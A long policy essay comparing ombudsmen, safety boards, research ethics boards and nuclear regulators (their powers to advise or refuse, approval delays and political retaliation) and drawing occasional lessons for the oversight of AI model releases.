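British ministers can reject the Parliamentary Ombudsman's findings, but a court may examine their reasons. The rule comes from a dispute over government leaflets published between 1996 and 2004. The leaflets encouraged people to stay in company pension schemes without warning them that they could lose money if a scheme closed, according to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. The Ombudsman reported in March 2006 that the leaflets were misleading and amounted to maladministration, and the minister rejected that finding the next day.

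The Ombudsman argued in court that a minister must treat such findings as correct unless a judge overturns them. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2008 (Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*). But it also held that a minister needed "cogent reasons" to reject a finding, because Parliament had given the job of making findings to the Ombudsman. It was not enough that a reasonable person might have reached a different view. The court ruled that the minister's rejection of the maladministration finding was irrational, as the New Law Journal reported.

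In *Equitable Members Action Group*, a 2009 case about the insurer Equitable Life, the court explained that cogent reasons must be more than a preference for the minister's own view. The test applies directly to findings of maladministration and injustice, but not to the remedy the Ombudsman recommends. A minister who refuses to pay compensation has to defend that choice in Parliament.

This distinction limits the ruling's effect, because a government can accept that it did wrong and still refuse to pay. But refusals are not always final. In 2010 a new government set aside about £1.5 billion for Equitable Life's customers, though this was much less than its own estimate of their losses.

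A similar test could strengthen an AI developer's duty to reply to a reviewer's findings. If the reviewer found that a model's safeguards were easy to bypass, the developer would need evidence to reject the finding, and a court could check whether it had any. But the developer could still accept the finding and launch the model anyway, unless the law also specified what it must do after accepting a finding.

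### The women's state pension case

In 1995 Parliament decided to raise the age at which women could claim a state pension from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010. The Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions should have started writing to the women affected in December 2006. The department started in April 2009, 28 months late. The Ombudsman concluded that the six women whose complaints it examined had lost chances to make informed decisions but had not suffered direct financial loss.

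The final report, published in March 2024, suggested paying each of these women between £1,000 and £2,950. It also called for a remedy for others who had suffered injustice. The government estimated that a flat-rate scheme could cost up to £10.3 billion, according to the pensioners' group CSPA (2026), though Which?'s *Waspi ruling* puts the figure at £10.5 billion. In December 2024 the government refused to pay.

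The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) challenged the refusal in court. The case brought to light a 2007 study that officials had left out of their advice to ministers. It included evidence on how many people read posted pension forecasts. The government agreed to reconsider and to pay more than half of the campaign's legal costs, according to WASPI.

On 29 January 2026 the government refused again. *Government's new decision* (UK Government, 2026) accepts the finding of maladministration and apologises for the delay. But it rejects the Ombudsman's reasoning about injustice, on the grounds that most of the women already knew the pension age was rising and many would not have read an earlier letter. In the 2007 study, 59% of women in their 50s and 30% of people in their 40s had read at least part of their pension forecast. The affected women were spread across both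 age groups at the time, so the government used a rough midpoint of 45%.

These figures are a better argument against paying every woman than against paying any. If 45% of several million women would have read a letter, many could have learned something useful, even excluding those who already knew. The forecasts also told people how much pension they might receive, and news that it would start years later than expected may be more striking. The government's stronger argument is that it would be very hard to establish now what each woman knew 20 years ago.

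WASPI's lawyers brought a new court challenge in May 2026 (Croucher, *Bindmans Leads New Judicial Review On WASPI Claim*, 2026). In October the government referred an MP back to its January decision (UK Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026). The government expected the litigation to cost it about £120,000 plus tax (UK Parliament, *Women against State Pension Inequality*, 2026).

The flat-rate scheme would cost about 86,000 times as much. Disappointing millions of women also hurts the government politically, but it has so far been willing to accept that. In Lohmann's model of central banks, this is a case where the penalty for overriding was far smaller than what the government had at stake. The courts made ministers consider evidence they had missed and explain themselves more carefully, but that did not change the decision.

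### An ombudsman with binding powers

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. It decides each case by what it considers "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances". If the customer accepts its final decision, the firm must comply and, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, has no formal route of appeal.

Firms cannot simply ignore such an ombudsman, but the government has moved to narrow its role. A Treasury review in July 2025 concluded that the service sometimes acted as a "quasi-regulator". A minister later said that in a small minority of cases its decisions effectively set minimum standards for firms (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27*). Setting standards is the job of the Financial Conduct Authority, the industry's regulator.

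The government set out its plans in the UK Government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), published in March:

- If a firm followed the regulator's relevant rules, the ombudsman must find that it acted fairly.
- If those rules are unclear, or a complaint raises a wider problem in the industry, the ombudsman must refer the issue to the regulator.
- Customers generally cannot bring complaints after 10 years, though the regulator can make exceptions.
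- The government will appoint the service's chair and approve the choice of chief ombudsman.

Most respondents to the government's consultation supported closer alignment with the regulator's rules, but these included financial firms, which stand to benefit. Some consumer groups doubted that the existing test had caused enough trouble to justify changing it. One member of the House of Lords objected that the ombudsman would have to side with firms that "ticked the right boxes" (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*). By late November the bill had passed the Lords and reached committee stage in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

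The government does not plan to make the ombudsman's decisions advisory. Its main complaint is that a ruling on one customer's case can act as a rule for the whole industry. An AI reviewer could provoke the same complaint if its decision about one model showed all other developers what they would have to do. Clear standards, set in advance by someone else, would reduce that risk but leave the reviewer less able to deal with a danger the standards did not cover.

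### Advisory bodies that governments closed

A government that dislikes a body's work may abolish it even if the body can only make recommendations. Ontario's child advocate could investigate the treatment of children in care and publish recommendations, but could not order anyone to follow them. In November 2018 the province's new government announced that it would abolish the office, which closed in May 2019. The provincial ombudsman took over its investigations, but no independent office took over its wider role of speaking up for children.

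The government presented the change as a way to save money and reduce duplication, and it also abolished the separate offices of the environment and French-language commissioners, so it is hard to tell how much the advocate's criticism contributed to the decision. A small advisory office may be easy to cut to save money, even when nobody is retaliating against it.

A case from the United States shows resentment more clearly. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to dismiss almost all the staff of three internal watchdogs: its civil rights office, its ombudsman for immigration detention and its ombudsman for immigration services. These offices could investigate complaints and recommend changes, but could not stop a deportation or close a detention centre. The department said they had obstructed immigration enforcement.

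Congress had created all three offices by law, so the department could not lawfully abolish them on its own. After advocacy groups sued, the department told the court it would keep the offices and rebuild them with fewer people. The law may have prevented their formal abolition, but it did not preserve the number of investigators available to handle complaints.

Congress can also remove its own advisers, as it did when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Many ombudsmen have worked for decades without being threatened, so these closures do not show that advisory bodies are usually shut down. But they weaken the argument that a body can avoid retaliation by giving up the power to block. An advisory body can still embarrass a government, and closing it may disrupt little else.

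### Safety boards and the duty to reply

Three US safety boards can only recommend changes, but federal officials must answer them:

| Board | Who must reply | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Secretary of Energy | 45 days, then 30 days to make a final decision if the Board stands by advice the Secretary rejected |
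| Chemical Safety Board | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency or Secretary of Labor, depending on who received the advice | 180 days |

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, though the Board itself decides whether each response is acceptable. Some recipients have a legal duty to reply, but companies and state governments do not.

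The Board can get quick results when public attention is high and a remedy is easy. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the Board recommended closing a nearby helicopter route whenever planes were using certain runways. The Federal Aviation Administration acted within days.

Advice that is expensive to follow can take much longer to be adopted. The Board began calling in 1969 for technology that could automatically stop a train before a collision. Congress did not require it on major railways until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The Board's advice gave Congress a ready solution, but for almost 40 years investigation and publicity were not enough to make the technology mandatory.

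The Chemical Safety Board has had similar trouble with dust explosions in factories. In 2006 it recommended that the Labor Department's workplace safety agency set a federal safety standard to prevent them. Two years later an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. The agency began work on a standard in 2009 but dropped it from its plans in 2017. An agency that can be made to explain its position under a duty to reply can still leave a difficult rule unfinished.

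The nuclear safety board has the strongest right to a reply, and its history shows how much that right depends on Congress. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting the Board's access to information. Congress strengthened the Board's legal right of access the next year, but the dispute over withheld material has since resumed. The Board issues few formal recommendations and does much of its work through letters and staff discussions, so an acceptance rate would measure only a small part of its influence.

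All three boards have been vulnerable to political decisions. The nuclear board has lost most of its members, as GAO and Shetty described. In May 2025 President Trump removed the transportation board's vice chair. Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, but Congress kept funding it. In its budget proposal for 2026, his second administration again called for closing the board.

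### What acceptance rates leave out

An ombudsman who expects a refusal may ask for an apology instead of compensation, or drop the request. Either choice can raise the acceptance rate while reducing what the ombudsman achieves. The European Ombudsman now puts more effort into settling disputes through dialogue, and institutions accept 89% of the solutions it proposes as a result. That rate is consistent with dialogue solving problems sooner, but also with the office asking for less.

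Acceptance rates also give every recommendation the same weight. Suppose an ombudsman makes 99 recommendations that cost £10,000 each and one that costs £10 billion. If the government accepts the 99 and refuses the other, the acceptance rate is 99%. Weighted by cost, it is about 0.01%. Cost is an imperfect measure of importance too, since a cheap repair could prevent a fatal accident.

An acceptance rate can overstate a body's influence, because some recipients would have made the change anyway. A railway that had already decided to replace its brakes could accept a safety board's recommendation to do so, and the board could record a success. The rate can also understate influence. It leaves out cases like the unpaid subcontractor's, where the institution gave way before the Ombudsman made a proposal, and mistakes that officials avoid because they expect an investigation.

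An AI oversight body could have a high acceptance rate because developers improved their documentation when asked, even if they refused to delay a dangerous model. Acceptance rates for policy advice from a company's outside panel, such as Meta's Oversight Board, also need to be broken down by how much change each recommendation required.

Better data could show how often advice changes a decision that someone wanted to make. For each recommendation, a public record would need to include:

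- what the recipient planned to do before it saw the advice;
- how much the change would cost and how serious a harm it was meant to prevent;
- whether the recipient agreed, what it actually did and when;
- whether the body had considered asking for something stronger.

Researchers could then count how many recommendations the recipient carried out one, three and ten years later, including only those it had opposed. They would have to establish the recipient's original plans from documents written before the advice arrived, because an organisation may later claim that it always intended a change it was forced to make. Some of the other information already exists. For example, the European Ombudsman released data behind its 2022 and 2023 acceptance rates after a request from Alaraby FOI (*Source data used to calculate acceptance rate of Ombudsman's recommendations*).

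The effect of a duty to reply is harder to isolate. The transportation board sends some advice to an official who must reply and some to companies that need not, but it asks them for different things. A fairer test would compare how the same kind of recipient responded to the same kind of recommendation before and after a duty to reply took effect. If recommendations that recipients opposed then succeeded more often, and the body had not started asking for less, the duty would probably be part of the reason.

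## Does the power to refuse cause delay?

For judging whether a power to block releases would delay AI development, research ethics boards are more useful than ombudsmen and safety boards, which provide little evidence because they cannot stop anyone. In most countries, scientists cannot start a medical study on people until a research ethics board has approved it, and researchers have measured the wait in hundreds of cases.

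### The rule and its origins

In the United States these bodies are called institutional review boards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), they can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. A university's officials may turn down a study that its board has approved, but under the Code's *Review by Institution*, they may not approve one that the board has not approved. These rules apply to research that federal agencies pay for. Boards have the same three choices over trials of products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

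The board's refusal is final, and a study has to wait until the board decides. A City Journal article on a book by Simon Whitney, a physician and critic of the system, adds that researchers have no way to appeal.

The boards arose because scientists had abused people in their experiments. Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners. In Tuskegee, Alabama, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease progressed. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, doctors deliberately infected some of them with hepatitis. *Filling the Network Gap in Research Ethics* traces the federal rules to the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after trying the Nazi doctors, and to the exposure of the Tuskegee study. The American researchers thought their work was acceptable, which is a strong reason to give someone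 else the power to refuse it.

### How long approval takes

In the most useful studies, researchers send the same protocol (a detailed research plan) to many boards, so differences in waiting time must come from the reviewers, their procedures or the applicants.

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) covers the approval of a brain injury study at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The study mostly observed patients and did not test a treatment. No board rejected it, and half the hospitals with complete records had all the approvals they needed within 114 days. The fastest approvals, in Serbia and Romania, took one day, and the slowest, in the UK, took 535 days.

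Other studies found shorter waits. When researchers sent two protocols to 34 German boards, the median time to a decision was 38.5 days and no board objected (*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*). In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, boards at 14 American sites approved a project an average of 14 days after receiving it. The sites had taken 45 days to submit it.

The most recent large comparison comes from a trial of pneumonia treatments. *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Hout, Mouncey and colleagues, 2025) measured how long 232 approvals took in 19 countries, counting until both the ethics committee and the national drug regulator had agreed. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the median was 19 days in the UK and 109 elsewhere. The widest gap was for a steroid treatment, which took 6 days to approve in France and 642 in Italy.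 The Italian figure includes a rejection, after which the researchers resubmitted the same document and got it approved.

That is the only outright refusal in these four studies. Boards can also use the power to refuse as a way to obtain changes, so a low refusal rate does not mean that the power has little effect. Before it would approve the brain injury study, the first board in 10 of the 18 countries asked questions or wanted revisions, often about patients' consent, blood samples or scans.

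In the pneumonia trial, however, van Hout and colleagues found that even the longer reviews changed protocols little or not at all. Much of the extra waiting therefore probably did not make patients safer.

Long waits are also far from universal. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* surveyed 106 researchers and 136 committee members. Only 11% of the researchers said that frequent delays significantly affected their trials, and the figure was 4% among committee members.

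### Counting the lives lost

Delay can cost lives if it holds back a treatment that works. In 2011 Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider published a way to estimate how many. They applied it to ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s which showed that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug prevented many deaths after heart attacks. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation before criticising it:

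- About 19,600 American patients a month could have benefited from the treatment.
- It reduced their risk of death by about 5.6 percentage points.
- Regulation delayed the trial's results by eight months.
- The results led doctors to treat an extra 75% of eligible patients.

Multiplying these together gives roughly 6,500 deaths. City Journal reports other estimates for the same trial of between 3,600 and 10,000.

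The eight months reflect slower American recruitment, not time spent waiting for a board. British doctors could enrol patients after barely mentioning the research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. The United States recruited about 12 patients a month and the UK 177. Whitney and Schneider assumed that with lighter consent rules the Americans would have kept up with the British, and the trial would have finished sooner. Their figure therefore estimates the effect of a consent rule, which Congress could have imposed without any board.

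Hunter argues that doctors should obtain informed consent whether or not a regulator makes them, so the resulting delay should not be blamed on regulation. He also points out that delaying a treatment that turns out not to work causes no deaths, and that the ISIS-2 trial was unusually successful.

His third objection is weaker. He says researchers work on other projects while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research stays about the same. But suppose a team completes one trial a year and each trial has to wait two months for approval. A team that keeps busy can still complete one a year, but patients get every result two months later.

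In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026), Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor, makes the much broader claim that ethics delays cause far more deaths than they prevent. However, most of his evidence concerns the time drug regulators take to approve finished medicines. In a reply to critics, *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026), he describes ethics boards more cautiously, as one of several contributors to delay.

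Nobody knows whether the boards' benefits outweigh these costs, because nobody has measured the benefits well. A 2011 review of research on American boards by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found little evidence on whether the boards protect participants. A study of committees' decision letters, cited by Hunter, suggests that most of the harms the committees prevented were minor, though the letters leave out any dangerous experiments that nobody proposed.

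Some boards also seem to spend their time on the wrong things. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study of 104 reviews at large American medical institutions. Boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half they did not compare the risks of the research with its benefits.

### Separating the causes

Any required approval takes some time. But the power to refuse cannot explain why the Serbian hospital waited one day and the British one waited 535, because both needed a board's permission. None of these studies compares boards that can refuse with boards that only advise, which would be the best way to measure the power's effect. They do contain evidence on several other causes of delay.

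**Repeated reviews.** Timmers and colleagues compared four ways of organising approval:

| Who reviewed the study | Median days to full approval |
|---|---|
| One local board | 50 |
| One national or central board | 98 |
| A central board, then a brief local check | 104 |
| A central board, then a full local review | 189 |

Waits were nearly twice as long with a second full review, but only slightly longer with a brief check. These reviews took place in different countries, so some of the gap may have other causes. A single local board was also faster than a central one. Central boards asked for more rounds of answers and revisions, which could mean they were more thorough or just fussier.

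*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 trials at five University of California campuses. Boards took longer when each staff member had more protocols to handle, and less time when more of the staff had professional certification. Extra checks by other offices, such as those for biosafety and billing, also slowed approval. Three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the unusually long committee reviews.

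The median wait at those campuses fell from 103 days to 62 within three quarters, while board directors received monthly reports on their data. The boards had the same powers throughout. But the study included only trials that boards both received and approved in 2014, so it left out any September application still waiting at New Year. That would have made waits in the later months look shorter than they were.

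**Missing or weak deadlines.** The US rules on these boards set no time limit for a first decision. During the period van Hout and colleagues studied, European law gave ethics committees 60 days to decide on a new drug trial and 35 days to decide on a major change to an existing one, but the clock stopped while researchers answered questions. The UK had the same statutory limits, yet its median was 19 days, compared with 109 elsewhere. A statutory deadline is evidently not enough to prevent delay, especially when reviewers can pause it.

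A board is more likely to be blamed for approving a study that kills someone than for delaying a good treatment, because nobody knows which patients the treatment would have saved. Undark (2024), drawing on Whitney's book, reports that the system was more efficient before 1998, when a congressional subcommittee investigated whether overworked boards were protecting people. The subcommittee concluded that the government could suspend federally funded research at institutions that broke the rules. A university could then lose years of work over one careless approval, but faced no such penalty for a slow one.

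This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a critic's account rather than a comparison of approval times before and after 1998. It would also apply to some advisers, because an AI oversight body that could only make recommendations might still delay its report if it expected to be blamed for missing a danger.

Some delays occur outside the review board. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, including 32 days back with the researchers, according to Hunter. Hospitals also have to sign a contract before joining a trial. Before the pandemic, this took a median of 196 days in the UK and 224 in the other countries van Hout and colleagues studied, longer than ethical and regulatory approval.

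The pandemic showed that these times can fall sharply without weakening anyone's power to refuse. The UK gave the pneumonia trial priority and stopped hospitals from renegotiating its standard contract. The median time to sign a contract fell from 196 days to 5, and approval times fell from 19 days to 8. France passed a law to create a fast track, and some of its committees met daily to assess COVID-19 studies. In the other countries taken together, approval took 115 days, slightly longer than before, even though everyone could see that waiting was harmful. Urgency seems to have helped most where governments changed the procedure.

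### One board in place of many

Until recently, an American trial at 50 hospitals could need approval from 50 boards, and each could demand its own changes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began requiring a single board for such studies in 2018. The requirement covered most other federally funded research from 2020.

There is little sign that this reform cut approval times sharply, as it should have if the number of bodies with the power to refuse were the main cause of delay. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reported that many boards and institutions were still struggling to put the rule into practice. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research*, a recent review of research on brain injury patients, found too little data to tell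 whether single review was more efficient or of better quality than local review.

The experience of StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke trials, suggests why the gains were small. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes how one board at the University of Cincinnati reviews studies for hundreds of sites. Each site must first sign an agreement to rely on the board. In 2014, the first sites took a median of 27 days to sign. When the network replaced the agreements almost a decade later, sites took more than 100 days on average, partly because the old agreements had not yet expired and there was little urgency.

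Some hospitals also still review studies that the central board has already approved. They remain responsible for their own patients and may not trust a distant board to protect those patients or the hospital's reputation. Linke and colleagues help run the system and consider it a success, but acknowledge that its approvals may take longer than those of independent boards.

In 2026, another researcher, Min-Fu Tsan, said the single-board rule had removed the delays caused by multiple reviews. Pearce replied that the rule does not cover most industry trials, and cited a study in which central approval took a median of 216 days from a project's first call. That figure includes researchers' preparation time, so it does not show how long the board itself took.

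Appointing a lead agency for AI may save little time if the other agencies keep repeating its tests. The June 2026 executive order divides model review among several agencies, each of which could question a developer separately.

### The board that was not there

An approval body can cause the longest delay by ceasing to exist. Under rules it issued in the mid-1970s, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare could not fund a study of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine an egg and sperm outside the body, until a national Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. Although the board was called advisory, each application needed its approval, according to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health.

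The board first considered the broader question of whether the government should fund this research at all. In 1979 it concluded that the research was acceptable on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation. According to a later account by the National Academies, the board held that an embryo deserved profound respect but did not necessarily have the full rights of a person.

The government disbanded the board in 1980, before it had approved any applications. The rule requiring its approval stayed in force, so researchers could not get federal money for IVF studies, even though no official had ever refused them. IVF research continued without federal funding, but the government could not support the field or set conditions on the work through its grants.

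Congress removed the requirement in 1993. BioWorld reported that NIH began receiving applications for research on embryos and IVF that summer, and that it had funded no embryo research since 1980.

The vacancy lasted 13 years partly because it suited the people in power. Hoke notes in *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research* that the Reagan and first Bush administrations both opposed abortion and believed that embryos had a right to legal protection. Either could have appointed a new board, but leaving it empty had the effect of a funding ban without their having to ask Congress for one. After the requirement ended, political opposition still blocked most of the funding, and in 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos.

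It is hard to say how much research the empty board prevented by itself. But while the board was empty, research was refused by default, and anyone who wanted the research had to win a political fight to change that. By contrast, when the nuclear safety board lost its quorum in 2025, the weapons sites it oversaw could keep working because they did not need its permission.

A law that required approval for every frontier model would carry the same risk as the IVF rule. A president who wanted to stop releases could leave the reviewer's seats vacant, and developers would have no decision to challenge in court. Lawmakers could prevent this by naming another official or a court to decide when the reviewer cannot.

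### Boards that approve too easily

A body with the power to refuse may also fail to use it. Most American review boards belong to universities, but others are independent businesses that charge for reviewing studies, and a company unhappy with a decision can take its next study to a competitor. Senator Warren's office (2023) said that private equity firms had made conflicts of interest worse by buying boards.

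In 2009 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on an undercover test of the system. Its investigators had invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to use inside patients' bodies, then sought approval to test the gel on people. One independent board approved the trial, which is the only approval a real company would have needed. Two other boards rejected the trial because they thought the gel was unsafe.

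Three boards are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and the two refusals show that a paid reviewer can turn a customer down. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* that people should judge boards by the quality of their reviews, not by whether they make a profit. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, replied that there were no data on the quality of either kind of board. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because their employers want the grants that approved studies bring in.

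Federal inspectors are unlikely to notice a lax board. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. It found that one of the agencies overseeing them aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year, so visiting every board would take that agency more than 500 years.

The Commerce Department could use GAO's method to test the verifiers that AI developers would hire under the FRONTIER Act. It would give each verifier a model with dangerous faults planted by testers. Verifiers who missed the faults could lose their licences before approving a dangerous model for a real customer.

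## Are regulators that can refuse cut back or abolished?

Opponents of a power to block AI releases expect developers and their political allies to retaliate against a regulator that uses it, by cutting its budget, narrowing its powers or closing it. If they are right, we should expect regulators to lose power after unpopular refusals and to fare worse than bodies that can only advise. American research ethics boards have kept their power to refuse for half a century, but the scientists whose research they delay have less political influence than large companies.

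Nuclear regulators are a good place to look for retaliation against regulators that refuse, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without their permission and a year's delay can cost the owner a lot of money.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress gave the first American nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, the job of both regulating and promoting nuclear power. Congress acted largely out of fear of falling behind other countries, according to a history from the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One commissioner had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

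The same officials therefore had to help an industry grow quickly and decide whether its plants were safe. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the officials were too lax about radiation limits, reactor safety and where companies could build. By 1974 the criticism was so strong that Congress decided to abolish the agency, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. Congress gave the regulatory work to the NRC, which has five commissioners and opened in January 1975.

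The people who attacked the Atomic Energy Commission mostly thought it refused licences too rarely. Congress abolished it but gave its successor the same power to refuse, with fewer reasons not to use it. A simple count of closures would show only that a regulator with the power to refuse licences was abolished.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter instead kept the five-member structure and gave the chairman more power. The NRC also survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history of the 1974 split.

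### What licensing costs, and who is to blame

The NRC rarely refuses an application outright. In January 2022 it turned down Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents, but Oklo was free to apply again. Applicants complain more often about time and money. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its first design. Some of that money paid for engineering that NuScale would have needed anyway. The NRC took more than three years to finish its technical review.

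The Trump administration blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the decline in reactor building. Its executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), says that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, and that only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. The administration blames excessive caution about remote risks, and argues that charging applicants by the hour rewards the NRC for working slowly. The incentive is plausible, but Congress requires the agency to recover most of its budget from fees, so if it charges less for one application, it has to find the money elsewhere.

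The two reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and their history suggests other causes too. The owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. Construction lasted until 2023 for the first reactor and 2024 for the second, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. The NRC also licensed new reactors in Florida and Michigan that utilities never built. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than the utilities had expected, and natural gas was cheap.

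Critics of the NRC can reply that its rules also make construction expensive, especially if it demands design changes after work has begun. It is unclear from the record how much of the expense came from the rules rather than from poor project management or a shortage of experienced builders. Licensing took years, but faster licensing alone would not have produced many more reactors.

### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

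Congress acted on the complaints first, telling the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to license nuclear power efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting its use or its benefits to society. The Act also cut the hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors, but it left the NRC's power to refuse a licence in place. The House passed it by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2, so there was dissatisfaction with the regulator in both parties.

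President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy". The order directs the NRC to:

- decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running;
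- cut its staff overall, though the teams that license new reactors may grow;
- reconsider its radiation limits;
- set strict thresholds for demanding design changes during construction;
- rewrite its regulations, and finish doing so within 18 months of the order.

The NRC may pause its licensing deadlines only if the applicant is at fault, a stricter rule than European ethics committees face. If the agency misses a deadline, a cap limits the fees it can charge. The order does not say that an application is approved automatically when the NRC is late, so a reactor still cannot run without a licence.

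In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the order does not change the NRC's formal authority but may reduce its real authority. A regulator with fewer people and less time will understand fewer of the designs it reviews. It could refuse more of them for lack of evidence, but a president who has ordered faster approvals is unlikely to welcome that.

### The removal of Christopher Hanson

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC until that January. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency opened, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Trump had appointed him in 2020, NOTUS noted, and Hanson's current term ran until 2029.

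Hanson said the president had given no cause, and Democrats in Congress called the dismissal illegal. A White House spokesperson said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Siegel and Tamborrino (2025), in *President Trump Fires Democrat Nuclear Safety Commissioner*). That is a reason to want a loyal commissioner, but it does not mention any licence Hanson had refused or delayed.

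The timing of Hanson's dismissal fits retaliation against a regulator that the president considered obstructive, but a wider campaign against independent agencies explains the dismissal at least as well. Trump also removed dozens of officials from other independent bodies that year, including the vice chair of the transportation safety board, which can only make recommendations.

The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, responded to the removal by warning that arbitrary dismissals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. An industry that dislikes a slow regulator may still want one whose approvals the public, investors and courts will trust.

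### Where the reforms stood in late 2026

The NRC has missed the order's 23 November 2026 deadline for finishing its new rules. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The agency did not finalise its first major change to reactor regulations under the order until 22 October.

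That rule lets companies use data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments have already tested. Applicants must still identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). A second rule speeds up hearings in which the public can contest a licence. These hearings used to take years and often began only after the staff had finished their technical review. The NRC will now start them as soon as it accepts an objection, and aims to finish most within about a year. The licensing standards stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

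The third change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the NRC on reactor hazards but cannot stop a licence. Trump's order told the NRC to shrink the committee to the legal minimum. A rule announced on 12 November directs its reviews towards "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the change (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). So the same order cut back both the NRC, which can refuse licences, and its advisory committee, because the administration thought they slowed down licensing.

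The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that the orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit its regulations to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy, "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe". The best evidence of independence would be a refusal, or a decision to let a deadline pass, in a case the White House cared about.

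The NRC is the strongest nuclear example for people who expect retaliation against regulators that refuse. According to the order, the agency should have approved more reactors, and the order reduces the staff, time and discretion it has to refuse them. But the order came 50 years after the NRC opened, and the agency has so far kept its power to refuse.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan abolished a nuclear regulator for being too weak. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Investigators commissioned by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. They blamed collusion among the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, and found that the regulator had known the plant needed better protection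 but had not insisted on it.

In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The new regulator wrote stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and utilities had to satisfy it before restarting their reactors. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024.

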